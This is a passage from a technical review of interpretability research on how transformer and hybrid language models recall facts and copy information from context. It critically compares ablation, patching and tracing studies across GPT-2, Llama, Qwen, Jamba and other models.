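Some evidence points in the other direction. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for individual feed-forward neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. For each of 200 well-known names, they chose the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the last token of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six blocks. The neuron for Barack Obama was the same for most misspellings and variants of his name.

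When the researchers multiplied this neuron's activity by −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 12.3% of its normal level on their scale, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 99.6%. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. The researchers then took 109 questions the model could answer, replaced the name in each with "X", and activated the matching neuron at that position. The right answer was among the model's top five tokens in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated another name's neuron.

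A negative multiplier makes a neuron write the opposite vector, which may push the model away from Obama rather than just remove the neuron's contribution. In the activation test, the researchers chose the best strength for each name, which probably produced a higher success rate than a fixed strength would have. They also found weaker and less consistent effects in other model families.

Finding a neuron for a name is different from finding a neuron for a fact. The results suggest that one early neuron can give access to many facts about Obama, and Yona and colleagues think those facts are distributed over later circuits. Some of the neurons aren't specific to one name. Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. So recognition of a subject can be highly localized in at least one model, while the retrieval that follows is spread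 out.

### The knowledge neuron critique

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, object to calling any of this storage of knowledge. They dispute both Dai and colleagues' and Meng and colleagues' versions of the claim that feed-forward weights store facts. They applied the same methods to grammar, where no fact about the world is involved.

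Dai and colleagues' method also worked on determiner-noun agreement, the rule that requires "this student" but "these students". In BERT, it identified one neuron for singular determiners and another for plural ones, both in the upper layers, where the method also finds neurons for facts. Setting the plural neuron to zero made words such as "these" and "several" less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't have to, so the neuron seems to track both the rule and which words often occur together.

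The effects were rarely strong enough to change the model's choice. Suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of its decisions between the right and wrong form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

They then repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing. The pattern of early feed-forward layers and late attention was no longer recognizable for grammatical agreement, where the model only has to choose between "this" and "these". That is consistent with Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about facts, if the pattern is specific to factual recall. But many individual facts didn't show the pattern either, which is more damaging to the hypothesis. An average over 1,000 prompts can show two clear regions even when many of the prompts don't, and Meng and colleagues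 had also found exceptions, such as Windows Media Player.

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. The disagreement is partly about what counts as knowledge. They expect it to survive reversing a statement or substituting a synonym, and edited models often fail that test. But a feed-forward layer that links "Space Needle" to "Seattle" contributes to factual recall in the sense used here, even if the link works only in one direction. Their evidence better supports the claims that the methods find more than facts and that the average division of labor between attention and feed-forward layers does not describe every prompt.

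### How stable and specific circuits are

The neuron studies and the whole-layer studies may disagree partly because they divide the network into pieces of different sizes. Li and Subramani's test of six tasks showed that whole layers serve many of them at once. They also measured how much the set of important components, called a circuit, varies from one example of a task to the next. For each example, they selected the top 10% of components using two scoring methods, then collected the components that appeared for at least half of a task's examples.

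| | Heads and whole feed-forward layers | Single feed-forward neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that is common to the task (median) | 88.6% or 78.4% | 3.9% or 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 or 5.4 points | 29.4 or 26.8 points |

Each table cell gives two figures, one from each scoring method. Large components recur across examples but are hardly specific to a task, while neurons are specific but rarely recur. Li and Subramani found the same trade-off in Gemma 2 2B when they used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. The main pattern also held when mean ablation replaced zero ablation, so it isn't just the result of damage from unnatural zeros.

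In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward layers. This makes it harder to infer from ablation where a fact is stored. If a feed-forward layer matters for addition and for copying a colour from the prompt, its importance for a factual question may have little to do with the fact. However, none of the six tasks is a simple completion like the Space Needle prompt. The closest are multiple-choice science questions. The models tested also have at most 4 billion parameters.

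The choice of scoring method also made a large difference. For the same task, the sets of heads and layers that the two methods identified overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Under one of the methods, the sets for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Whether a component counts as part of a circuit can therefore depend more on the scoring method than on the task.

### Disabling recall and reasoning separately

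In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report a clearer separation between recall and reasoning. They compared the activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30 recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning questions. They labelled layers, heads and neurons by the kind of question for which they were more active, then disabled each group.

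| Disabled components | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

This is the pattern of a double dissociation. Losses on the matching task are about seven times those in the random control, while losses on the other task are close to the control. Taken at face value, this is good evidence that the two groups have partly different functions.

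However, the test used only 30 questions of each kind, so a loss of 15% is four or five answers, and a loss of 2% is less than one. The control figure therefore can't be a count of right answers from a single pass, and must be an average or use some other form of scoring. Changing a few questions could change the result considerably. The model also kept most of its recall ability, either because it had other ways to recall the facts or because the researchers missed important components.

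The two sets of questions differ in more than whether they require recall or reasoning. Some of the reasoning questions are long puzzles about unfamiliar languages. Others include the answer in the prompt. One states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, so a model could copy "Europe". The components may respond to these differences in format. The division by depth is also doubtful. Fartale and colleagues describe early layers as supporting recall and later ones as supporting reasoning, but the layers they classify most consistently as reasoning layers are 1, 2 and 18, while their recall layers extend to 25.

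Both abilities have a gap of 12 points on Li and Subramani's measure of specificity. Intervening on recall's own group reduced recall by 15%, and intervening on the other group reduced it by 3%. The corresponding losses for reasoning were 14% and 2%. The 12-point gap lies between the gaps for whole components and for neurons, which is plausible for groups that mix the two. The groups also mix attention with feed-forward components, so the experiment can't show which kind of layer recall or reasoning depends on more.

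## Which layers retrieve and copy information from the context

When the answer is already in the prompt, a model can find it and copy it to the last position instead of recalling it. In a pure transformer, only attention can move information between positions, so copying must fail if every attention layer is removed. Experiments that intervene on the model can show more than this, including how attention heads select what to copy and whether feed-forward layers take part. They can also test models that have other ways to move information between positions.

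### Naming the indirect object

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

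A model can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any that appears twice and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that carry out a version of this procedure.

- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before.
- Previous token heads and induction heads produce the same signal by a longer route. A previous token head copies information about the first "John" to the word after it, and an induction head at the second "John" then attends to that word.
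- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") bring the signal to the last position, where it turns the attention of later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name into the output.
- Negative name mover heads also attend to the names, but lower their scores.
- Backup name mover heads take over the copying when the usual name movers are missing.

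To test whether these heads are enough, the researchers mean-ablated all the others. They took the averages from sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar. Every original sentence repeats one name, so averages over those sentences would have preserved that clue too. With only the 26 heads working normally, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of its original value, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

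The list of heads isn't complete, though. Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the circuit and checked whether this reduced the performance of the circuit and the whole model equally. For some combinations of heads, the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart.

The architecture requires some head to bring "Mary" to the last position, but attention could bring both names there and leave a feed-forward layer to choose between them. In GPT-2 small, much of the choice happens earlier, in the queries that control where the name movers attend. Patching the S-inhibition heads' contribution to those queries made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to "John".

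They also found that the S-inhibition heads mainly transmit a position. Replacing these heads' outputs with ones from sentences that had different names in the same places lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Using outputs from sentences with "Mary" and the first "John" swapped lowered it to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. The signal therefore mostly encodes where the repeated name first occurred, and to a lesser degree which name it was, although the architecture doesn't require this.

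If the circuit relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" should make the model answer wrongly more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while mentioning "John" again there instead lowered it to 0.4%.

### The part left to feed-forward layers

All 26 components are attention heads, but Wang and colleagues left every feed-forward layer intact while testing them, so the 87% figure applies to the heads working with all 12 feed-forward layers.

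In a separate experiment, removing the first feed-forward layer made the model prefer the wrong name. Removing any one of the other 11 had little effect, but removing all 11 together reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. Ablating single layers therefore understated the combined effect of the later ones.

It's less clear what they contribute, because removing 11 layers might disrupt almost any task and the experiment had no comparison task. A model that could no longer copy names at all should end up near zero, but this result was negative. The model favoured the name that appears twice, as we would expect if the copying still worked but the signal to avoid "John" had been lost. Wang and colleagues left the question open.

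The first feed-forward layer may just complete each token's representation. To check that the name mover heads copy names, the researchers took a name's vector after this layer and multiplied it by each head's value and output matrices. The same name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### How information can travel without attention

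Hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent or state-space layers, provide a sharper test. A state-space layer keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, and updates it at every token:

s(t) = A(t) s(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t) s(t) + D(t) x(t)

Here x(t) is the vector that the layer receives at position t, s(t) is the state, and y(t) is the output. A controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, B controls what it adds to the state, and C controls what it reads from the state. D passes the current input directly to the output.

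Suppose the state is a single number and the prompt contains the door code 7, followed by a thousand irrelevant tokens. If B is 1 at the code and 0 everywhere else, and A is always 1, the state is still 7 at the end and the layer can output it. If A is 0.99 instead, the state shrinks to about 0.0003. Because A and B can depend on the input, a model can learn what to keep.

State-space layers are worse suited to exact retrieval than attention, though they are capable of it. Their state has a fixed size, so they have to select what to keep before they reach the question, while attention can search the vectors of all earlier tokens once the question is known. If retrieval fails when attention is removed from a hybrid model, the failure is evidence about what the other layers learned.

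### Removing attention from RecurrentGemma and Jamba

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested two sizes of RecurrentGemma, which uses attention in about a third of its layers, and Jamba-Mini-1.6, which uses it in one of every eight. They inserted a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco into up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays, then asked the model to retrieve it. They used 100 prompts, one for each combination of ten context lengths and ten positions for the sentence.

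Zeroing all the attention heads while the model generated its answer reduced retrieval to 0% in all three models. Repeating the essays and the question, which can help state-space models, did not restore it. But Jamba still retrieved the sentence almost perfectly when the researchers kept only the 5 of 32 heads that concentrated their attention on the fewest tokens.

Removing attention also hurt Jamba on tasks other than finding the hidden sentence. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, it lost about 42 points with no attention and 6 points with 5 heads. Michalak and Abreu also say that the version with 5 heads preserved 84% of MMLU performance. These figures are inconsistent, because if 6 points were 16% of the original score, that score would be 37.5, which can't fall by 42. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tests, removing all attention lowered the score by only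 6.6 points. This suggests that the model still worked to some extent, although most GLUE tasks have two possible answers, so guessing already scores well.

A more precise intervention on the smaller RecurrentGemma makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation. The intact model scored 50.3% on retrieval. Blocking only the attention to the hidden sentence during generation lowered the score to 3.7%. Keeping only the attention to that sentence raised it to 85.7%, so attention to the surrounding essays had been interfering with retrieval.

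Michalak and Abreu show that the models they tested, which have both attention and recurrent layers, need attention to retrieve one particular sentence. All 100 prompts used that sentence and the same question. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, but they did not intervene on the recurrent layers, so they have not shown that those layers contribute nothing.

### Comparing the two kinds of head in one model

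In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) zeroed each of the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B, one at a time, on a synthetic task in which the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model must return the value for one key. They kept the 20 heads whose removal hurt performance most, replaced the other 492 with state-space heads, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original model.

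Repeating the ablations on the hybrid brought accuracy below 70% for 11 of the 20 attention heads but only 5 of the 492 state-space heads. The comparison favours attention because the 20 heads were chosen for their importance to this task. Still, training could have shifted the work to the new state-space heads but mostly did not.

Ablating single heads could also have missed a role that several state-space heads share. When Bick and colleagues reduced the state from 64 numbers to 8 and kept all 20 attention heads, accuracy on the synthetic task fell from 99.3% to 90.0%. With 4 numbers, it fell to 72.6%. The state-space heads therefore contribute to retrieval, even though hardly any of them is essential on its own.

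The researchers also varied the number of attention heads they kept.

| Attention heads kept | Synthetic retrieval | Extracting facts from web pages | Knowledge questions, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 27.7% | 101.4% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 101.3% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 72.5% | 101.9% |
| 512 (original model) | 99.3% | 78.6% | 100% |

State-space heads can evidently retrieve some information without attention, but poorly. Ten attention heads, about 2% of the original number, make up most of the shortfall in retrieval.

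The last column, which is relevant to factual recall, covers six tests of general knowledge and common sense. Scores stayed the same even when no attention heads were left. The hybrids inherited the original model's feed-forward layers, so we would expect this if those layers hold most of the knowledge. But the researchers trained the state-space heads to reproduce the outputs of the layers they replaced, so these heads could have learned any facts in the attention weights.

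Bick and colleagues describe two roles for the attention heads that matter for retrieval. If the prompt contains the line "scallops:50", a gather head collects the word and the number at the line break that follows them. An aggregate head later searches the line breaks for the one that matches the question. The gathering step resembles how a model combines the tokens of a subject's name at the name's last token.

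Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, also found that hybrid models rely mainly, but not entirely, on attention to infer a task, such as naming a country's capital, from examples in the prompt. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples and inserted it into prompts whose examples had been shuffled. In two hybrids, the outputs that did most to restore the right answer came mainly from attention heads. But in Hymba, which runs attention and a state-space layer called Mamba side by side in every block, adding the recorded outputs to the attention heads alone helped less than adding them to both attention and Mamba. They found that the same kind of output also drives this ability in a pure Mamba model, which has no attention.

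Hybrid models tend to learn to retrieve with attention even when their other layers could do some of the retrieval. Experiments on pure transformers can't show this. The other layers did play some part in retrieval in both studies that measured their contribution.

### Reassembling split words

Before a model can look up the Space Needle, attention has to combine the pieces of the name. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this step by taking ordinary words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and splitting each into two. To check whether the model could reconstruct the word, they measured the cosine similarity, at layer 30 of 32, between the vector at the split word's last token and the vector of the intact word.

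The model reconstructs some split words much better than others. The similarity is 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or". Busigin and Pinter collected more than 6,000 pairs of words with the same last token, like these, and more than 6,000 with the same first token, such as "folder" and "food". In each pair, they patched one layer's output at the second token from the successful word into the failed one. In this example, a patch counted as closing 100% of the gap if it made the vector resemble "poor" as closely as in the successful run.

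| Patched output at the second token | Same last token ("poor", "error") | Same first token ("folder", "food") |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | 53% | 1% |
| Feed-forward, best layer | 28% (layer 2) | 53% (layer 1) |

Busigin and Pinter number the layers from zero, so layer 1 is in the second block. They conclude that attention transmits information about the earlier token and that the feed-forward layer combines that information with the current token.

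Much of the result in the attention row follows from the experiment's design. In "poor" and "error", the second token is the same, so any difference at its position must have come through attention. In "folder" and "food", attention reads the same first token, so its outputs for the two words are similar (average cosine similarity 0.95, compared with 0.74 when the first tokens differed) and there is almost no difference to transfer. The 1% figure confirms that the pairs are well matched, but it is weak evidence about the model.

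The more surprising findings are that so much of the transfer happens in a single layer and that it is much stronger within words than between them. Patching the same attention layer between pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", which don't form one word, closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same adapted measure. Three heads accounted for most of the effect. Their output has a cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the finished word's embedding, so they don't output an assembled word.

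The evidence that the feed-forward layer combines the tokens is weaker than the evidence for transfer. The layer's output in "folder" also contains information about the second token, "lder", which the run on "food" lacks. Patching that output could therefore help by supplying the missing token, which later layers could combine with "fo". Ablation gives the claim about combining some further support. Zeroing the feed-forward output in layer 1 lowered the similarity of successful words from 0.95 to 0.78, and no other feed-forward layer had a larger effect.

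Busigin and Pinter also multiplied this output by factors between 0 and 4 and found that the similarity changed smoothly. They take this to rule out the kind of discrete look-up that the key-value reading suggests. But scaling the result of a look-up would also affect later layers gradually, so the test doesn't show how the layer computed its output.

In longer words, the intermediate tokens relay information. Replacing the vectors at all intermediate positions with those from the failed word lowered the similarity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. The process still finished early, mostly by layer 2 for two-token words and layer 6 for six-token words.

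The researchers found both stages in all twelve models they tested. The number of layers depended on the model's positional encoding, which represents the order of tokens. Models with rotary encodings took one to five layers, and those with learned absolute encodings took five to ten. GPT-J uses a rotary encoding and GPT-2 XL uses a learned one, which may be why Meng and colleagues found that attention in the earliest layers mattered more in GPT-J.

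These results support what earlier studies of recall inferred from the architecture, that early attention helps to assemble names. The method can't test this on names like "Space Needle", because it needs a single-token version of the name for comparison.

### When the prompt contradicts a fact

An answer in the prompt may conflict with one the model learned in training. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues created this conflict with 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small scored the copied answer ("Google") above the true one ("Apple") in 96% of cases.

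Ortu and colleagues measured how much each layer's output at the last position directly favoured "Google" over "Apple". Attention layers had a larger effect than feed-forward layers in almost every block, with most of the effect after the fifth. This is partly built into the task, since "Google" can only reach the last position through attention. The measure also leaves out whatever feed-forward layers did earlier, at the position of "iPhone", to make "Apple" available.

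Two heads, in layers 10 and 11, accounted for about 70% of the total effect favoring the true answer over the copied one. They attended to "Google" and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%.

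These heads are the two negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, where they lower the score of "Mary", the correct answer. They seem to suppress copied words in general, which in Ortu and colleagues' prompts favors an answer that the model has recalled by other means. This does not show that the heads store facts or detect falsehoods. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025) compares competing explanations of how such heads suppress an answer.

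Other replications confirmed the main pattern in GPT-2. *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) also found that the competition occurs mainly in later layers and that a small set of attention heads drives it. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small could give the true answer to only 5,179 of the original 10,000 prompts. After they corrected the dataset, the intervention still raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

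The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer, or switching off the one that most favoured the copy, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the larger model spreads this function over more heads, or reading the heads' outputs directly failed to identify the right ones.

The prompt's wording affected the results as much as the heads did. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer 49.8% of the time without any intervention. The original format makes the model more likely to repeat the preceding sentence, so it exaggerates how strongly copying dominates recall.

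They found a more basic problem in the choice of facts. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and most product names in these categories begin with the manufacturer's name, as in "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". The intervention made the true answer more common than the copied one only in these two categories and in internet and telecoms. The model can copy "Honda" from the prompt instead of recalling who makes the Honda Aviator. Many of the prompts may therefore have tested a competition between two words that the model could copy.

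## When interventions or model families disagree

Boosting a few attention heads changed GPT-2 small's answers far more than Llama 3.1 8B's, so a result from one model may not hold for another. The same doubt applies to factual recall, because the best-known tracing experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Choe, Cho and colleagues (*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, 2025) tested 17 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, including several Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further. They concluded that Qwen-based models store many of their facts in the earliest attention layers. However, the results of one of their three interventions contradict those of the other two, and the overall pattern has another possible explanation.

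### Three interventions on Qwen

For each model, Choe and colleagues took 100 facts that it completes correctly and intervened at the last subject token.

The first experiment added noise to the subject and then restored the original activations. Restoring early feed-forward layers had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, but in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention layers had the largest effects.

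The next intervention, severing, restored a clean vector but held either attention or feed-forward layers at their corrupted values. For each kind, it targeted the layers where that kind's effects were most concentrated. For attention in the two Qwen-based models, that was the fourth layer.

| Share of the restoration effect lost | Feed-forward severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
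| DeepSeek model based on Qwen | 83.60% | −0.14% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |

By this test, all four models depend mainly on feed-forward layers. Qwen's results look almost the same as Llama's. Attention matters more in GPT-2 XL than in the other three models, although GPT-2 XL is supposed to rely on it least.

Finally, they zeroed the outputs of five consecutive attention or feed-forward layers in an ordinary run. They measured the effect with a version of Geva and colleagues' attributes rate that also counts tokens close in meaning to the Wikipedia words. Zeroing early feed-forward layers lowered this rate substantially in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In the two Qwen-based models, zeroing early attention layers also lowered it substantially.

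Choe and colleagues trust the knockout over the severing test. They argue that severing an attention layer doesn't fully suppress attention, because information can reach its destination by other routes. They may be right, but severing would also give a low figure if early attention in Qwen only assembled the subject's name.

### Storing facts or assembling names

In the earlier Space Needle example, the name is split into the tokens "Space", "Need" and "le". Suppose that early attention only copies information about the first two tokens to the position of "le", and that feed-forward layers then look up the city.

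Name assembly predicts all three of the results for Qwen, including the one that seems to conflict with the others. Restoring attention's clean outputs at "le" would have a large effect, because it would bring back what the heads had collected from "Space" and "Need" and let the feed-forward layers do the look-up. Knocking out attention would hurt recall, because the feed-forward layers would be left with "le", which ends many words. Severing attention would change little, because the rest of the name is still noisy in that test, as it was in GPT-J.

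There is independent evidence that early attention does this assembly. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the last piece of a split word attends strongly to the piece before it in the first two or three layers, and that this attention then falls by up to about 90%. Whole words also attend to the token before them in those first layers, but much less. According to *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), early attention concentrates on nearby tokens, and in the first few layers attention writes larger vectors than the feed-forward layers do. These are measurements of attention weights and vector sizes, so they show where assembly probably happens but not that recall depends on it.

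The order of the two steps matters as well. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) points out that a model can't add facts about Seattle at "Space", which might continue as "Space Jam" or "Space Station". If the later tokens receive no information from the earlier ones, the model may not recognize the name. Busigin and Pinter saw this kind of failure when they split "advanced" into "advance" and "d". Llama 2 7B then predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had started a new word. A knockout that caused the same failure in a name would remove the related words that Choe and colleagues counted, even if the feed-forward weights still held every fact.

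The results fit equally well with a version of attention storage in which an early head reads "Space" and writes "Seattle" at "le", much as some later heads in GPT-2 XL link "Helsinki" to "Finnish". Severing would not detect this either, because the head would be reading a noisy token. The severing result is mainly evidence against heads that look up facts from the vector at "le" itself.

Severing Qwen's feed-forward layers caused a loss of 83.55%, which favours name assembly. Without those layers, the restored vector recovered little of the answer, whatever attention had contributed to it. This isn't conclusive, because severing can also interfere with the answer, as in GPT-2 XL.

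### Names with a single token

Choe and colleagues also considered whether Qwen's pattern might come from subjects with several tokens. They repeated the restoration on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, which leave no subject tokens to combine. Early attention still had a stronger effect in the two Qwen-based models than in the GPT family. They concluded that the reliance on early attention is an intrinsic property of Qwen.

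This is the best evidence against explaining the whole effect by name assembly, but it doesn't establish storage. Attention heads can attend to their own position. In the clean run, a head at the subject reads the clean token and writes a transformed copy of it. Restoring that copy to a noisy residual stream gives later layers a clean signal of the subject's identity, whether or not the copy contains any facts. If the subject is the first token of the prompt, the causal mask restricts the head to attending to that token.

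Single-token subjects would allow a much fairer severing test, because no other part of the name would remain noisy. If early attention looks up facts from the subject's own vector, severing it should now reduce recovery in Qwen. Choe and colleagues ran only the restoration, not the severing, on prompts with single-token subjects. They found that the effect at the token just after the subject increased in every model, which suggests that some of the processing moves there when the name is short.

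For longer names, a researcher could separate the two readings by restoring the clean outputs of the early attention layers at the last subject token while holding the feed-forward layers there fixed.

| Intervention at the last subject token | Early attention only assembles the name | Early attention supplies facts |
|---|---|---|
| Restore attention outputs | Answer recovers | Answer recovers |
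| Restore the vector, sever attention | Little is lost | Little is lost if the heads read earlier tokens of the name |
| Knock out attention | Recall suffers | Recall suffers |
| Restore attention outputs, sever feed-forward layers | Little recovers | Much recovers |

The predictions differ only in the last row. Fixing the feed-forward layers at their average outputs, as well as at their corrupted outputs, would show how much of the loss came from interference.

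Another approach moves weights between models instead of activations. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) object that patching or ablating an activation also overwrites everything earlier layers put into it, so a researcher can't tell whether a component retrieved a fact or passed it on. They trained four models on new facts, such as which actors appear together in invented films, then ran the original versions with the newly trained weights only in chosen components at chosen tokens.

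Using all the new weights at the first actor's name and at the last token of the prompt nearly restored the trained model's performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none of it. At the last token, the attention weights had to come from a model trained on the same kind of sentence, but not necessarily on the facts being tested. The feed-forward weights in the final layers had to come from a model trained on those facts.

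This is fairly direct evidence that attention learned the task and feed-forward layers learned the facts. But the facts were added after the original training, and none of the four models was a Qwen model. Grafting only the early attention weights at the subject in a Qwen model would test Choe and colleagues' claim directly.

### How different Qwen is

Other measurements suggest that Qwen differs from Llama less sharply than Choe and colleagues' conclusion implies. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced Qwen2.5-7B with the same noise level, restoring ten layers at a time. They found that the main site was the early and middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token, and that early attention was a secondary site. Llama-3-8B had the same main site but not the secondary one.

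Park and Jo found the same two sites in Dream, a model that started from Qwen2.5's weights but learned to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Zeroing ten feed-forward layers at a time did the most damage in the places tracing had identified (rank correlation 0.98). They didn't knock out attention, so this confirms that the feed-forward layers matter but not that they matter more than attention.

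Choe and colleagues' results for larger Qwen models are consistent with this. In their appendix, they describe attention and feed-forward layers as contributing jointly in the Qwen family. Other families have exceptions too. Llama-3.2-3B had no clear attention effect under restoration, but knocking out its early attention damaged recall. GPT-2 Large had an early attention effect under restoration, and one DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent knockout results.

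Choe and colleagues looked for a feature of the architecture that would explain the differences and didn't find one. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B have feed-forward layers of similar width (14,336 and 13,824 neurons), but they classify one as relying on feed-forward layers and the other on attention. The number of heads and the vocabulary size don't explain the pattern either. Meng and colleagues had suggested that GPT-J's early attention effect might come from its having few blocks, but GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium have fewer blocks and show no clear effect of this kind.

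Some of the difference in effect size could come from how confident each model is. Park and Jo found that the right answer had an average probability of 0.71 in Llama-3-8B and 0.49 in Qwen2.5-7B. In all four of their models, restoration recovered a larger share of the answer for the third of facts whose answers had the highest probability than for the third whose answers had the lowest. Choe and colleagues report raw gains in probability on facts chosen separately for each model. This makes it harder to compare Qwen with Llama, but matters little for comparing attention with feed-forward layers within Qwen.

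There is good evidence that early attention plays a larger part in recall in Qwen than in most other models tested, but we don't yet know whether Qwen's early attention layers store facts.

### Noise or a swapped subject

Both of these studies corrupted the subject with noise, and that choice alone can change the results. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped subjects in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. A pair might cover the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. They restored five adjacent feed-forward layers at a time at the last subject token.

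The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, as Meng and colleagues had found, but the peak was barely noticeable with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the peak is an illusion, and noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than adding noise did, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. So there is no fixed correction for results obtained with noise.

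Zhang and Nanda's evidence that noise also disrupts the model's normal processing comes from the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name ("Mary" in the drink example). On clean prompts, these heads give that name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the names makes the heads favor the other name instead. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide this choice recovers the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

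Something similar could happen with facts. After noise is added, restoring clean feed-forward outputs might help partly by repairing general damage, and researchers would mistake that repair for recall. Still, noise can't be the only source of the early feed-forward effect, because Khwaja and colleagues also found an early effect in Llama-3.1-8B when they swapped the drug class in the prompt.

### Positions and windows

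The choice of measure affects how important the last subject token looks. Zhang and Nanda summed the feed-forward effects over all layers at that token and divided the total by the same sum for the middle subject tokens.

| Last subject token relative to the middle ones | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token seems to matter most when effects are measured by probability after a swap, but it matters less than the middle tokens when they are measured by logit difference after noise. Its prominence in Meng and colleagues' results, which used probability, is therefore partly due to how they measured effects.

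The number of layers restored at once also affects the result. When Zhang and Nanda restored one feed-forward layer at a time in GPT-2 XL, the peak at layer 15 was weak. Restoring windows of three, five or ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the separate effects. They recommend starting with single layers and using a window only when the individual effects are small.

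Windows also complicate the knockouts in Qwen and Llama. A five-layer window that starts at the bottom of the network removes the layers that prepare every token for later processing. Zhang and Nanda discount the large effects in GPT-2's first three layers because the first feed-forward layer strongly affects the output whatever the task. The same objection applies to the early feed-forward knockouts in GPT-2 XL and the early attention knockouts in Qwen. Repeating the knockouts on text that requires no factual recall would show how much of the damage is general.

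### Zero or the mean

The choice of replacement seems at first to matter much less for ablation. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied grammar in seven models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they found the 1% of entries in the residual stream vectors that best distinguished correct from incorrect sentences. They then replaced these entries with either zero or a mean and measured how often the model still preferred the correct sentence.

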